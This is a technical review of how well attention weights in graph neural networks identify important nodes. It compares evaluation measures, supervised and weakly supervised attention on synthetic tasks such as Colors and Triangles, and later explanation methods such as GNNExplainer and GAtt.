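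$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.40} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.15} \approx 0.11 + 0.60 = 0.71.$$

Nodes with a label of zero add nothing to the sum. Attention on them raises the loss only because the weights must sum to one, which leaves less for the green nodes. The loss is therefore the same whether the 0.45 of misplaced attention falls mostly on one red node, as it does here, or is spread evenly over three. An even spread does lower the AUC, to 0.75, because the second green node then ties with all three red nodes.

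The factor $\beta/N$ can make the attention term large. With $\beta$ at 100, the attention term for this graph is about 14, whereas a count that is off by one adds only 1 to the squared error. The workshop version had no $\beta$ and divided the sum by $N$.

### Where the measures disagree

An older measure adds up the attention on the correct part of the input. *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (2016) applied it to networks that describe pictures. For each word of the caption, the measure sums the attention weights inside the part of the image that the word refers to. In the paper's illustration, four weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12 fall inside the marked region, for a score of 0.54. The same sum over the green nodes of the five-node example is 0.55.

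Knyazev and colleagues chose AUC partly because they thought this sum could be too optimistic in extreme cases, such as when attention is uniform or all on a single node. The table shows the three measures for several sets of weights on the same graph.

| Weights (green, red, green, blue, red) | Sum on green nodes | AUC | KL sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
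| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.21, 0.193, 0.21, 0.193, 0.193 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The second row supports the complaint. Nearly all the attention is on one green node, so the sum is almost perfect, although the network has missed the other green node completely. AUC falls to 0.75, and the KL sum is the worst in the table. Uniform attention always gets an AUC of 0.5, because every pair ties. Its sum is the proportion of important nodes, which is 0.4 here but would be 0.8 if four of the five nodes were green.

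AUC has the opposite fault, visible in the last row. The weights are almost uniform and more than half of the attention is on the wrong nodes, but the AUC is perfect because every important node ranks above every unimportant one. Pooling with a well-chosen threshold depends on this order, but a perfect AUC does not justify reading a weight of 0.21 as a fifth of the explanation.

AUC also ignores the grading of the Triangles labels, because it counts any node with a label above zero as important. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, asked whether AUC treated importance as yes-or-no, and suggested Spearman's or Kendall's rank correlation if the ranking was what needed testing. In the graph with two triangles, the labels are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. A network that gave weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and almost nothing would put the important nodes in the wrong order but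 still have an AUC of 1. The KL sum, about 0.23, would reflect the mistake. Rank correlations would too, but they need a rule for nodes that pooling has already deleted, and different rules can give very different results.

On large graphs, the AUC can be close to 1 even when the ranking has errors that matter. A Colors graph with ten green nodes and 190 others has 1,900 pairs of one green and one non-green node. If nine green nodes rank first and the tenth ranks below 19 of the others, the AUC is 0.99. But any threshold low enough to keep all ten green nodes also keeps those 19 others, and the count of green nodes may be badly off.

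An AUC of 0.5 is a weak baseline when a simple feature correlates with node importance. Ranking the nodes of the original five-node graph by degree alone gives an AUC of 0.83 on the Triangles labels. On clean MNIST-75sp images, ranking by brightness gives a perfect score by definition.

### What the published code trains towards

Implementations can change the targets by departing from these definitions. Debian's *colors_topk_pool.py* is an example script for Colors from PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs. It sets $\beta$ to 100 but passes the stored labels through a softmax before using them. With labels of 0.5 for the two green nodes and zero for the other three, the softmax produces targets of about 0.26 for each green node and 0.16 for each of the others, so nearly half of the target attention goes to nodes that don't matter. The more green nodes a graph has, the smaller each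 label is and the flatter the targets become. The green nodes still have the highest targets, so attention weights that matched the targets would still have a perfect AUC.

The script also computes the attention loss only on nodes that remain after pooling. If the network gives a green node such a low weight that pooling removes it, the node doesn't contribute to the loss, even though this is the error the labels should correct most strongly. Results from this script are therefore an imperfect test of training with the paper's labels.

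### Scoring networks that have no attention

Networks without attention have no attention weights to score, so Knyazev and colleagues computed the AUC for these networks from leave-one-out scores. This AUC measures how well the nodes the network relies on match the labels, whereas an AUC for attention measures only how well the weights match them. If the attention AUC is lower, attention may have made the network depend on the wrong nodes, or the weights may only be a poorer guide than leave-one-out scores to the nodes it depends on.

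## What training experiments on these tasks found

Knyazev and colleagues trained networks on all three tasks and varied the signal used to train the attention. Their results were the first evidence on whether training makes attention focus on the nodes that matter.

### Networks and training conditions

In a graph convolutional network (GCN), each node averages the vectors of its neighbours. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums them, which preserves counts, and then applies extra layers. Both were weak on some tasks, so Knyazev and colleagues built ChebyGIN, whose layers can also average over neighbours several steps away. On Colors and MNIST-75sp they used the simpler ChebyNet instead, which lacks GIN's sums and extra layers. They trained each network at least 10 times from different random starting values, and 100 times on Colors, where results varied more.

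Some networks had no attention and passed every node to the readout. The others used one of four kinds of attention. Unsupervised attention was trained only on the prediction loss, which is the usual practice. Supervised attention was also trained on the importance labels, through the KL term. Weakly supervised attention used the same term, with another network's leave-one-out scores as the targets. In the upper-bound condition, the importance labels themselves served as the attention weights, so the attention was not trained.

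The leave-one-out score of node $i$ compares the output $y$ for the whole graph with the output $y_i$ for the graph without that node:

$$\alpha_i^{WS} = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}.$$

The table gives mean accuracies and AUCs in percent. The model is ChebyNet for Colors and MNIST-75sp and ChebyGIN for Triangles, and all models with attention use threshold pooling. "Recoloured" graphs are the larger Colors graphs with unseen colours. Standard deviations of 4 or more appear after the ± sign. The AUCs in the first row come from leave-one-out scores.

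| Attention | Colors, original | Colors, recoloured | Colors AUC | Triangles, larger | Triangles AUC | MNIST-75sp, noisy | MNIST-75sp AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15 ± 7 | 99.8 | 30 | 79 | 80 ± 12 | 72 |
| Unsupervised | 80 ± 30 | 11 ± 6 | 67 ± 31 | 26 | 77 ± 4 | 80 ± 23 | 78 ± 31 |
| Weakly supervised | 100 | 73 ± 14 | 99.9 | 30 | 88 | 88.8 ± 4 | 96.5 |
| Supervised | 100 | 75 ± 17 | 99.8 | 48 | 96 | 92.3 | 100 |
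| Labels as weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 94.8 | 100 |

### Colors

Unsupervised attention ranked green nodes poorly, with a mean AUC of 67 to 79 across GIN and ChebyNet and both kinds of pooling. Leave-one-out scores reached 99.2 to 99.8 in the networks without attention. These figures come from different networks, so the gap does not show that leave-one-out scores explain a network better than its own attention does.

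The runs also differed widely, which the averages don't show. On Colors, a node's score depends only on its colour, so in any graph with only the three training colours, a given network ranks all the green nodes first, in the middle or last. A mean of 67 with a standard deviation of 31 probably comes from a mix of runs that ranked green first and runs that did not.

The networks without attention had a nearly perfect leave-one-out AUC, yet they counted correctly on only 15% to 26% of recoloured graphs. Small errors spread over many nodes would produce the results in the table, though Knyazev and colleagues did not check whether this was the cause. Suppose a network adds 1 to its count for each green node and 0.01 for every other node. In a graph with 5 green nodes and 20 others, the output is 5.2, which rounds to the right answer. With 195 others, it is 6.95, and the rounded count is off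 by two. Removing a green node still changes the output a hundred times as much as removing a node of another colour, so the AUC is 1 in both cases.

Supervision helped most on these recoloured graphs, where GIN's accuracy rose from 26% without attention to 89% with supervised attention and threshold pooling. This is the gain of more than 60 points mentioned in the paper's abstract.

### Triangles and MNIST-75sp

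The gap between attention and leave-one-out scores was much smaller on Triangles. With ChebyGIN, unsupervised attention reached an AUC of 76 or 77, depending on the pooling, compared with 79 for leave-one-out scores. With GIN, attention reached 63 or 68, compared with 77. Nodes with many neighbours tend to belong to more triangles, and Knyazev and colleagues report no AUC for ranking nodes by degree, so it is hard to know whether any of these results come from detecting triangles.

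Supervising attention did not help a weak network on larger graphs. On Triangles, a supervised GIN with threshold pooling had an AUC of 76 and was right on 22% of the larger graphs, the same as a GIN without attention. ChebyGIN learned the attention targets much better, and its accuracy on larger graphs rose from 30% to 48%.

On MNIST-75sp, there was no consistent gap between unsupervised attention and leave-one-out. ChebyNet's unsupervised attention averaged 78 with threshold pooling and 52 with top-k pooling, with standard deviations over 30, while leave-one-out scored 72. The leave-one-out score was low even though ChebyNet without attention recognised 97.4% of clean digits. This would be expected if the classifier does not need most individual patches and also uses dark ones. Using the labels as weights slightly reduced ChebyNet's accuracy on clean images, to 96.9%, which is consistent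 with dark patches carrying some information.

A less prominent result weakens the case that attention needs supervision on these tasks. When Knyazev and colleagues computed the attention scores with a two-layer network instead of a single vector, unsupervised attention reached an AUC of 92 on MNIST-75sp. Its accuracy was 88.4% on the noisy images, about level with weak supervision, and 88.3% on the images with three noisy colour channels, slightly above full supervision. The same change raised the AUC on Colors to 91, but accuracy on the larger graphs was still only 24%.

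### How wrong weights reinforce themselves

On Colors, the best scoring vector points along (0,1,0), so Knyazev and colleagues measured how good each random start was by its cosine similarity with that direction (1 is identical, −1 is opposite). They trained GINs without supervision from starts with similarities of −0.75, 0.75 and 1, for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) in case a bad start only delayed learning. Only the network that started at the optimum reached high accuracy over the combined test sets. With supervision, all three reached perfect accuracy, and the start affected only how long that took. Their earlier workshop paper describes one badly started network that recovered somewhat after 200 epochs but never caught up.

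They call this a chicken-and-egg problem. The attention needs good features to find the important nodes, and the rest of the network needs good attention to learn good features. Their argument looks at how training changes a weight $w$ in the layers that compute the node vectors. With the attention held fixed,

$$\frac{\partial(\alpha_i x_i)}{\partial w} = \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial w}.$$

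If the scoring vector starts at (3,0,0) in the five-node graph, each red node gets a weight of 0.465 and each green node 0.023. All else equal, each red node then influences the update twenty times as much as a green node, and the layers adapt to the nodes that wrongly get the larger weights.

The scores have a similar problem. For the plain weighted average $y = \sum_i a_i v_i$, raising node $i$'s score changes the output at the rate $a_i(v_i - y)$, so the prediction loss barely moves the score of a node that has almost no weight. The gradient of the KL term with respect to the score is instead $\alpha_i - \alpha_i^{GT}$, apart from the factor $\beta/N$. For a green node with little weight and a label of 0.5, this is about −0.48, and its magnitude grows as the weight shrinks. This calculation is not in the paper, but it explains how supervised networks escaped from bad starts.

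A good start is also rarer in higher dimensions. Knyazev and colleagues counted a start as good if its similarity exceeded 0.5. A random direction meets that threshold a quarter of the time in three dimensions, about 2% of the time in 16, and less than 0.2% of the time in 32. When they gave the attention 32 input features on Colors, the mean AUC without supervision was 69 and accuracy on recoloured graphs was 1%. Drawing larger starting values from a normal distribution made unsupervised attention more likely to succeed, though success was still unlikely. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper complained that it raised the initialisation problem without solving it.

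### Nearly perfect is not good enough

Across the 100 runs on Colors, accuracy came close to 100% only when the attention AUC was almost perfect, and accuracy was much lower even at an AUC of 99. Knyazev and colleagues describe this dependence as exponential and suggest it may hold in more realistic applications.

Some of that steepness comes from the AUC scale, since on a large graph an AUC of 0.99 can still leave enough nodes misranked to make an exact count wrong. The slope might be much gentler on a task where a few misranked nodes matter little. The runs also differed in more than their attention, so the pattern across them is a correlation.

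Triangles offers only partial confirmation, because no trained network's attention was accurate enough. On larger graphs, supervised ChebyGIN reached an attention AUC of 96 but a classification accuracy of 48%, while the same architecture reached 99.4% accuracy with the labels as its attention weights. Knyazev and colleagues infer that classification accuracy would rise sharply once attention became accurate enough.

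That inference is less certain than it seems, because the labels encode the count the network has to predict. Every triangle has three nodes, so the labels' denominator, $\sum_j T_j$, is three times the number of triangles, $T$. A node that belongs to exactly one triangle has a label of $1/(3T)$. In the five-node graph with the extra edge, the smallest nonzero label is 1/6, which gives $T = 2$. Colors labels encode the count even more directly, since each green node's label is one divided by the count. A network that receives these labels as weights could learn to read the count from them, so the upper bounds may exceed what a correct ranking of the nodes would achieve alone.

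### Training attention on another network's leave-one-out scores

Most datasets have no importance labels, so Knyazev and colleagues proposed weak supervision. They first train a teacher network, which has the desired architecture but no attention or pooling between its layers. The trained teacher then makes a prediction for every training graph, plus one for each node with that node removed. A graph of 25 nodes therefore needs 26 predictions, which the teacher makes only once. The leave-one-out formula turns the changes in prediction into scores that sum to one. A new student network with attention then trains on the prediction loss and the KL term together, with the teacher's scores in place of the labels.

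On Colors this worked nearly as well as real labels, with accuracies of 73% and 75% on recoloured graphs. On MNIST-75sp the result is less clean than it appears. Knyazev and colleagues set the target to zero for dark superpixels in the weakly supervised networks too, and brightness is what defines the labels in that task. This may be part of the reason why the student's AUC was 96.5 when leave-one-out scores reached only 72. (The 72 also covers noisy test images, and the teacher scored clean training images, where it may have done better.)

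The paper's claim that weak supervision came close to full supervision does not hold on Triangles. The student's AUC rose to 88, but its accuracy on larger graphs was 30%, the same as with no attention.

Weak supervision also changes what the attention weights represent, because it trains the student to reproduce the teacher's reliance on each node. The training does not check whether the student relies on the same nodes. If the teacher had learned to count red nodes by mistake, the targets would be red nodes, and the student's attention would be wrong too.

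Knyazev and colleagues used three real datasets. In COLLAB, each graph is a researcher's network of collaborators, and the task is to name the field of physics. In PROTEINS and D&D, the task is to tell enzymes from other proteins. They trained on small graphs and tested mostly on larger ones. The subscripts give the largest number of nodes in a training graph.

| Dataset | No attention | Unsupervised | Weakly supervised |
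|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB₃₅ | 65.9 ± 3.4 | 65.7 ± 3.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 |
| PROTEINS₂₅ | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 75.6 ± 1.4 | 76.2 ± 0.7 |
| D&D₂₀₀ | 29.7 ± 4.9 | 51.9 ± 5.3 | 54.3 ± 5.0 |
| D&D₃₀₀ | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 77.2 ± 2.9 | 78.4 ± 1.1 |

Weak supervision beat unsupervised attention in every row, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The reviewer who raised the initialisation problem thought the variance made this improvement insignificant. That depends on the number of runs, which the paper gives as 10 in the main text and 100 in the appendix. Each difference is about one standard error if there were 10 independent runs per condition, and more than three if there were 100. However, the 100 runs shared ten data splits, so they were not fully independent.

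The D&D₂₀₀ result without attention is odd: 29.7% is far worse than random guessing between two classes, and even the best result, 54.3%, is not much better than chance. None of these datasets has importance labels, so Knyazev and colleagues could not compute an AUC. They based their claim that weakly supervised attention picks out more relevant nodes on example pictures and on expectations, such as that central nodes matter in a collaboration network.

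### Good attention with bad counts, and the reverse

Two of the results on Colors show that the quality of attention and the quality of predictions can differ. The table compares each result with a network that shows what went wrong. "Larger" graphs have up to 200 nodes, in colours seen during training.

| Network | Original | Larger | Recoloured | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, supervised, top-k pooling | 87 | 39 ± 18 | 28 ± 8 | 99.9 |
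| GIN, supervised, threshold pooling | 100 | 96 ± 9 | 89 ± 18 | 99.8 |
| ChebyNet, unsupervised, top-k pooling | 100 | 11 ± 7 | 6 ± 6 | 79 ± 20 |
| ChebyNet, no attention | 100 | 93 ± 12 | 15 ± 7 | 99.8 (leave-one-out) |

The two supervised GINs ranked the nodes equally well, but the first was right on 28% of recoloured graphs and the second on 89%. They delete different nodes. The first uses top-k pooling, and the example Knyazev and colleagues give for Colors keeps a share of 1.0, so the network deletes nothing and attention only rescales the node vectors. Up to about 200 low-weight nodes stay in the graph, and the next layer's constant term can still give each a small effect on the count. The second deletes nodes whose attention is below a threshold of 0.05. A graph has at most ten green nodes, so perfect attention gives each at least 0.1 and keeps them all, while the other nodes are deleted.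 The AUC of 99.9 alone does not show that the first network fails on most of the larger graphs.

In the opposite case, unsupervised ChebyNet counted perfectly on ordinary graphs despite an AUC of 79. The AUC covers all the test sets together, so it may have been higher on the ordinary graphs alone, but a mean that low makes it unlikely that every run ranked green nodes first. The network probably kept every node here too, so its later layers could compensate for poor weights. Softmax weights depend on how many other nodes a graph has, so a correction that works for 25 nodes can fail for 200. Accuracy on the larger graphs dropped to 11%, compared with 93% for the same kind of network without attention, so testing accuracy only on ordinary graphs would have missed both the poor ranking and the drop.

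These settings also matter for the argument that a pooled network can use only the nodes it keeps. At a share of 1.0 the network keeps every node, so the argument is true but uninformative. The share for Triangles was 1.0 or 0.97. Without supervision, the threshold for Triangles was as low as 0.0001. Attention split evenly over 100 nodes would give each one 0.01, so few nodes are likely to fall below that threshold. Pooling removed more nodes on MNIST-75sp, where top-k kept 30% of them, and in one setting for PROTEINS, where a threshold of 0.1 leaves at most nine. But on those datasets pooling came after message passing, so the vectors of the remaining nodes already included features of deleted neighbours.

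Supervised threshold pooling on Colors comes closest to justifying the argument, because the scores there depend only on the input colours. But the order of the layers also matters. Debian's version of the experiment computes the scores from the raw colours but runs a round of message passing before deleting any nodes, so a deleted node can still affect the count through its neighbours.

### Later work on Colors and Triangles

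Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *On Exploring Node-feature and Graph-structure Diversities for Node Drop Graph Pooling*, reran both tasks with the settings Knyazev and colleagues had suggested. Ordinary top-k pooling scored 70% on the original Colors graphs and 30% on larger ones, while self-attention pooling scored 59% and 10%. These scores differ from the 2019 results, where an unsupervised GIN with top-k pooling scored 99.6% and 17%, but in both studies scores dropped sharply on larger graphs.

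Liu and colleagues changed how the network chooses nodes. Each node gets several scores instead of one, the ranking uses their absolute values, and training randomly drops some scores. With these changes, top-k pooling reached 99.96% on the original graphs and 83% on the larger ones, but self-attention pooling reached only 11% on the larger graphs. They credit the gain on Colors to keeping nodes with dissimilar features, which fits poorly with a task that needs only the green nodes. The initialisation results suggest another explanation. With absolute values, a scoring vector that initially points directly away from green still ranks green nodes highly, and using several vectors gives more chances of a good start than using one. Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy on these tasks, so it is unclear whether the new scores pick out green nodes any better.

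*Tackling Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (2023) addresses the shrinking of softmax weights in large graphs by multiplying the weights by the number of nodes, and it takes a maximum over nodes as the readout. The multiplication cancels the shrinkage exactly if important nodes make up a constant share of the graph. Colors caps the number of important nodes, so the multiplication would overcorrect. If green nodes score 3 and the rest score 0, each of two green nodes would have a rescaled weight of 2.3 in a graph of five nodes and 16.9 in a graph of 200.

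Other researchers have used the tools more than they have studied the question about attention. *PF-GNN* (2024) uses accuracy on the larger Triangles graphs as a general test of whether a network generalises. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.pool.sag_pool* cites the 2019 paper and offers its threshold as an option. If the user doesn't set one, the layer keeps the top-scoring nodes and scales them with a tanh function instead of a softmax.

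Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-Based Supervision of Attention in Graph Neural Network*, cite the 2019 results as evidence that attention suffers from a lack of direct supervision. They propose a way to supervise edge attention without attention labels or a teacher. Their method runs a layer twice, once with the learned weights and once with substitutes, such as random weights or weights that make each node attend only to itself. It then trains the network so that the difference between the two predictions favours the correct class. Wang and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of attention quality and report better accuracy on standard benchmarks. However, the difference reflects how much the learned weights as a whole contribute to the right answer, so a network could score well even if its weights ranked the neighbours in the wrong order, judged either by importance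 labels or by how much the network relies on each neighbour.

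## Attention compared with other attribution methods on labelled graphs

Knyazev and colleagues compared attention only with leave-one-out scores. Other researchers have compared it with gradients and with methods designed to explain GNNs, also on graphs with importance labels. These researchers used attention weights from GATs, so their results apply directly to weights on messages and only by analogy to softmax weights over nodes.

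### Houses in a random graph

In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) built synthetic graphs by attaching many copies of a small pattern, or motif, to a larger graph. Their BA-Shapes dataset has 80 five-node "houses", each a square with a triangular roof, attached to a random base graph of 300 nodes, with some random edges added as noise. The network must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base graph. The nodes have no features, so the network can use only the pattern of edges.

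For a node in a house, the importance labels mark the edges of that house, though Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021) warn that the house may not match how the network decides. The AUC here compares the house's edges with edges outside it. Three more datasets work the same way. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids.

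GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues proposed, looks for a small set of edges that is enough to preserve a prediction. It learns a mask $M$ with one entry per edge by solving

$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big).$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of edges around the node, $y$ is the network's prediction, and $\sigma$ maps each mask entry to a value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the corresponding edge. Extra penalties keep the mask small and push its entries towards 0 or 1. The edges with high entries form the explanation, and the method optimizes a new mask for each prediction.

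Ying and colleagues compared their method, GNNExplainer, with two simpler ones. One scores an edge by the gradient of the network's loss with respect to that edge. The other uses a GAT's attention weights, averaged over layers. They said it wasn't obvious which layer's weights to use, because in a graph with cycles a node's direct neighbour can also be its neighbour's neighbour.

| Dataset | Averaged attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
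|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| BA-Community | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 |

Attention scored lowest on all four datasets, though always above the 0.5 expected from chance. The improvement of up to 43% claimed in the abstract is over attention on Tree-Grid, since the proposed method's score of 0.875 is 1.43 times attention's 0.612.

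However, the attention scores come from a different network than the one the other two methods explained. Only a GAT has attention weights, so Ying and colleagues trained one for each dataset alongside the separate GNN. If the GAT recognised houses in some other way, its attention would agree less with the labels even if it described the GAT perfectly. Low agreement in the table could therefore mean either that attention explains the GAT poorly or that the GAT works differently from the GNN.

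Ying and colleagues also objected in principle that a GAT computes one set of weights for the whole graph, so an edge has the same score whichever node's prediction we want to explain. But an edge can be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's. On BA-Shapes, an edge in one house is usually irrelevant to a node in a different house. The objection is sound for averaged attention, but Shin and colleagues later showed that the same weights can also produce scores that differ from node to node.

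### What later papers did with the baseline

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small network to score edges for many predictions at once. It kept averaged attention as a baseline, again from a separately trained GAT. It also changed the standard of comparison for MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Ying and colleagues had faulted attention for missing the carbon rings in these molecules. The PGExplainer paper notes that the rings occur in both kinds of molecule and so do not distinguish them. Its labels mark only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups, so ignoring the rings no longer counts as an error.

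*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists attention scores for six datasets. For the four in the table above, they match the 2019 scores to the third decimal place. They also lack the standard deviations that accompany every method except attention and the gradient, so the paper probably copied them. GNNExplainer's scores do have standard deviations, over ten runs, and they are much lower than in 2019: 0.742 on BA-Shapes and 0.540 on Tree-Cycles. In this newer table, attention beats GNNExplainer on five datasets out of six. (The caption calls the scores "faithfulness", although they measure label agreement.)

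The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) similarly found that PGExplainer fell short of its originally reported results on BA-Shapes and BA-Community. A ten-point difference between methods in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Other benchmarks leave out attention, including *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, which compares eight explanation methods.

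### Molecules with a known rule

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues took most of their tasks from chemistry. In four of them, the network has to predict whether a molecule contains certain groups of atoms: a benzene ring; a fluoride and a carbonyl; an unbranched alkane and a carbonyl; or an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. The atoms in those groups are the important nodes.

The data are balanced so that every combination of present and absent groups is equally common. In the fluoride and carbonyl task, a quarter of the molecules have both groups, a quarter have neither, and half have only one. If the two groups always occurred together, a network could ignore one of them, and the labels would mark atoms it didn't need to use. A molecule with two benzene rings has three acceptable explanations (either ring, or both), and each method receives the highest of its scores against the three.

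In another task, the network predicts a number instead of a yes or no. The number comes from the Crippen model, a chemistry formula that estimates how a substance divides between water and octanol, which is a measure of solubility. The formula adds up a contribution from each atom, fixed by the atom's type, so a good attribution should rank the atoms by their contributions. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues scored the ranking with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of atoms in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs.

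This task puts attention at a disadvantage, because attention weights cannot be negative even when contributions are. Suppose three atoms contribute 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4, and have attention-based scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The scores rank the atoms correctly by the size of their effect. But they put the third atom first when it should come last by contribution, so two of the three pairs are in the wrong order and tau is −1/3.

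The labels are also less reliable here than in the balanced tasks, because a network might predict the total without using Crippen's atom-by-atom rule. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely because the networks were accurate. However, if two types of atom nearly always occur together, a network can shift some of one type's contribution to the other and still predict the total accurately.

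### Why attention did poorly on the molecules

The two strongest methods were class activation mapping (CAM) and integrated gradients. CAM applies when the network sums its final node vectors $x_i$ and multiplies the result by a learned vector $w$. Each node's score is $w \cdot x_i$, so the scores add up to the output, apart from any constant. Integrated gradients starts from a blank graph $G'$, with the same edges as the real graph $G$ but every atom and bond "unspecified", and follows the gradient of the output $y$ as the features change from blank to real:

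$$(G-G')\int_0^1 \frac{dy\big(G'+t(G-G')\big)}{dG}\,dt.$$

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues ran 195 model configurations for each combination of architecture, method and task, and analysed the 10% with the best predictions, all more than 95% accurate. This prevents a method from scoring poorly just because the network never learned the task. However, their list of architectures for this scan includes GCNs and two other kinds of network but not GATs, the only ones with attention weights, so it is unclear how carefully they tuned the GATs.

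They report that attention performed poorly and, with some surprise, that most of the other methods, which don't use the attention weights, did worse on GATs than on other architectures. Part of attention's low score may therefore come from the way GATs solve these tasks.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues observe that CAM and integrated gradients, which did well, are directly related to the predicted label. Attention weights lack this direct relation because a GAT computes them before it produces its output. They are the same whether we want to explain why the network predicted a benzene ring or why it was not more certain.

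Normalization also puts attention at a serious disadvantage when the labels mark which parts of the whole molecule matter. Every atom's incoming weights sum to one, even if the atom is far from any relevant group, so a GAT can redistribute attention among each atom's neighbours but cannot reduce the total attention in an irrelevant part of the molecule.

The conversion from edge scores to node scores also favours atoms with many bonds. If every atom in fluorobenzene (a benzene ring with one fluorine attached) spreads its attention evenly, the fluorine scores 0.375 and the carbons score between 0.625 and 0.958, leaving out hydrogen and messages from an atom to itself. In a network trained to detect fluoride, attention would have to be strong enough to offset this gap for the fluorine to rank first. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues cautioned that they had tried only one conversion and that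 another might do better.

They also noticed that attributions agreed less with the labels late in training, even when the networks showed no overfitting. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore get different explanation scores just because one trained for longer, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing separately trained networks.

### Shuffled labels and a planted clue

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues then damaged the training data in two ways. In one experiment, they shuffled the labels of a varying share of the training molecules, from none to all. More shuffling made the networks perform worse, and a good method's agreement with the importance labels should have fallen too. They used Kendall's tau to measure the correlation between performance and agreement. CAM had the highest scores overall.

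This test can catch a method that highlights the right atoms regardless of what the network has learned. Such a method's agreement with the labels would stay high as the network deteriorated, so the correlation would be low. But a method that is already near chance on a good network also gets a low correlation, because its agreement has no room to fall. A low score would therefore add little information about a method that already matches the labels badly, as attention did.

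The other experiment introduced a spurious correlation into the training data. The correct label depended only on whether a molecule contained a group P, but a growing share of the training molecules with P also contained an irrelevant group Q. As this share grew, the networks got worse at recognising molecules with P alone and better at recognising those with both. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues therefore treated P and Q together as the correct explanation and checked whether attributions increasingly highlighted both. Attributions from CAM and integrated gradients showed this trend most consistently.

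The planted clue comes closer to testing faithfulness, because the expected explanation is based on what the network has probably learned rather than on the original rule. It still relies on a guess about the network. When P and Q always occur together, a network can succeed by detecting Q alone. A method that highlighted only Q would describe that network perfectly but score lower for leaving out P.

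A third experiment altered test molecules slightly without changing the prediction or the correct explanation. No method's accuracy changed on average, though CAM's scores varied least.

### Following attention to the node it affects

Shin and colleagues argued that averaging was to blame for much of attention's poor record. Their alternative, GAtt, traces each message to the node whose prediction needs explaining. For target node $v$ in a network with $L$ layers, the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ gets the score

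$$\phi_{ij}^{v}=\sum_{m=1}^{L}\big[\alpha^{(L)}\alpha^{(L-1)}\cdots\alpha^{(m+1)}\big]_{vj}\;\alpha^{(m)}_{ji}.$$

Here $\alpha^{(m)}_{ji}$ is the weight that layer $m$ gives to the message from $i$ to $j$. The matrix product in brackets multiplies the weights along each path from $j$ to $v$ through the later layers and sums over the paths. No layers follow the last one, so only its messages sent directly to $v$ count.

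Shin and colleagues' example of a weight of 0.9 followed by one of 0.25 comes from a two-layer GAT's prediction for node 27, and the message starts at a neighbour, node 40. Node 40 also sends a message in the second layer, which has a weight of 0.25 and goes straight into the prediction. The edge's score is

$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475.$$

The average, 0.575, is fairly close, but averaging makes larger errors on more distant edges. Node 70 is a neighbour of node 40 but not of node 27. Suppose its message to node 40 has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Averaging scores this edge 0.9, well above the edge from 40 to 27. But the second-layer message arrives at node 40 too late to affect node 27, and the first-layer message reaches node 27 only through a connection with a weight of 0.25. GAtt therefore scores the edge 0.225, less than half the score of the nearer edge.

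The next table shows the results of both methods on the five-node graph, where nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and nodes 4 and 5 form a tail. The network has two layers and spreads its attention evenly at every node. Each entry is the sum of the values for the edge's two directions.

| Edge | Averaged attention | GAtt for node 1 | GAtt for node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0 |
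| 2–3 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 4–5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.92 |

GAtt's scores depend on the node whose prediction is being explained, which addresses Ying and colleagues' objection that attention scores are the same for every node. Averaged attention, by contrast, gives its highest score to the edge between nodes 4 and 5, even when explaining a two-layer model's prediction for node 1, which that edge does not affect.

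The same table also gives a reason to be careful with GAtt. If the correct explanation for node 1 is the triangle, GAtt gets a perfect AUC and averaged attention gets 0.33, although the attention is completely even. GAtt succeeds here because the graph's shape gives edges close to the target a larger share of the total. This could also affect its results on BA-Shapes, where the correct edges surround the node.

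### GAtt on BA-Shapes and Infection

Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on BA-Shapes and on Infection, a random graph of 5,000 nodes in which a few are infected. The network predicts how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one, up to the number of layers. The correct explanation is the path from the infected node to the target node, and they scored only nodes with a single shortest path. Compared with BA-Shapes, closeness to the target is a weaker sign that a node belongs to the explanation, because a node can have several neighbours and only one of them lies on the path. High scores on Infection are therefore better evidence that the learned weights carry information.

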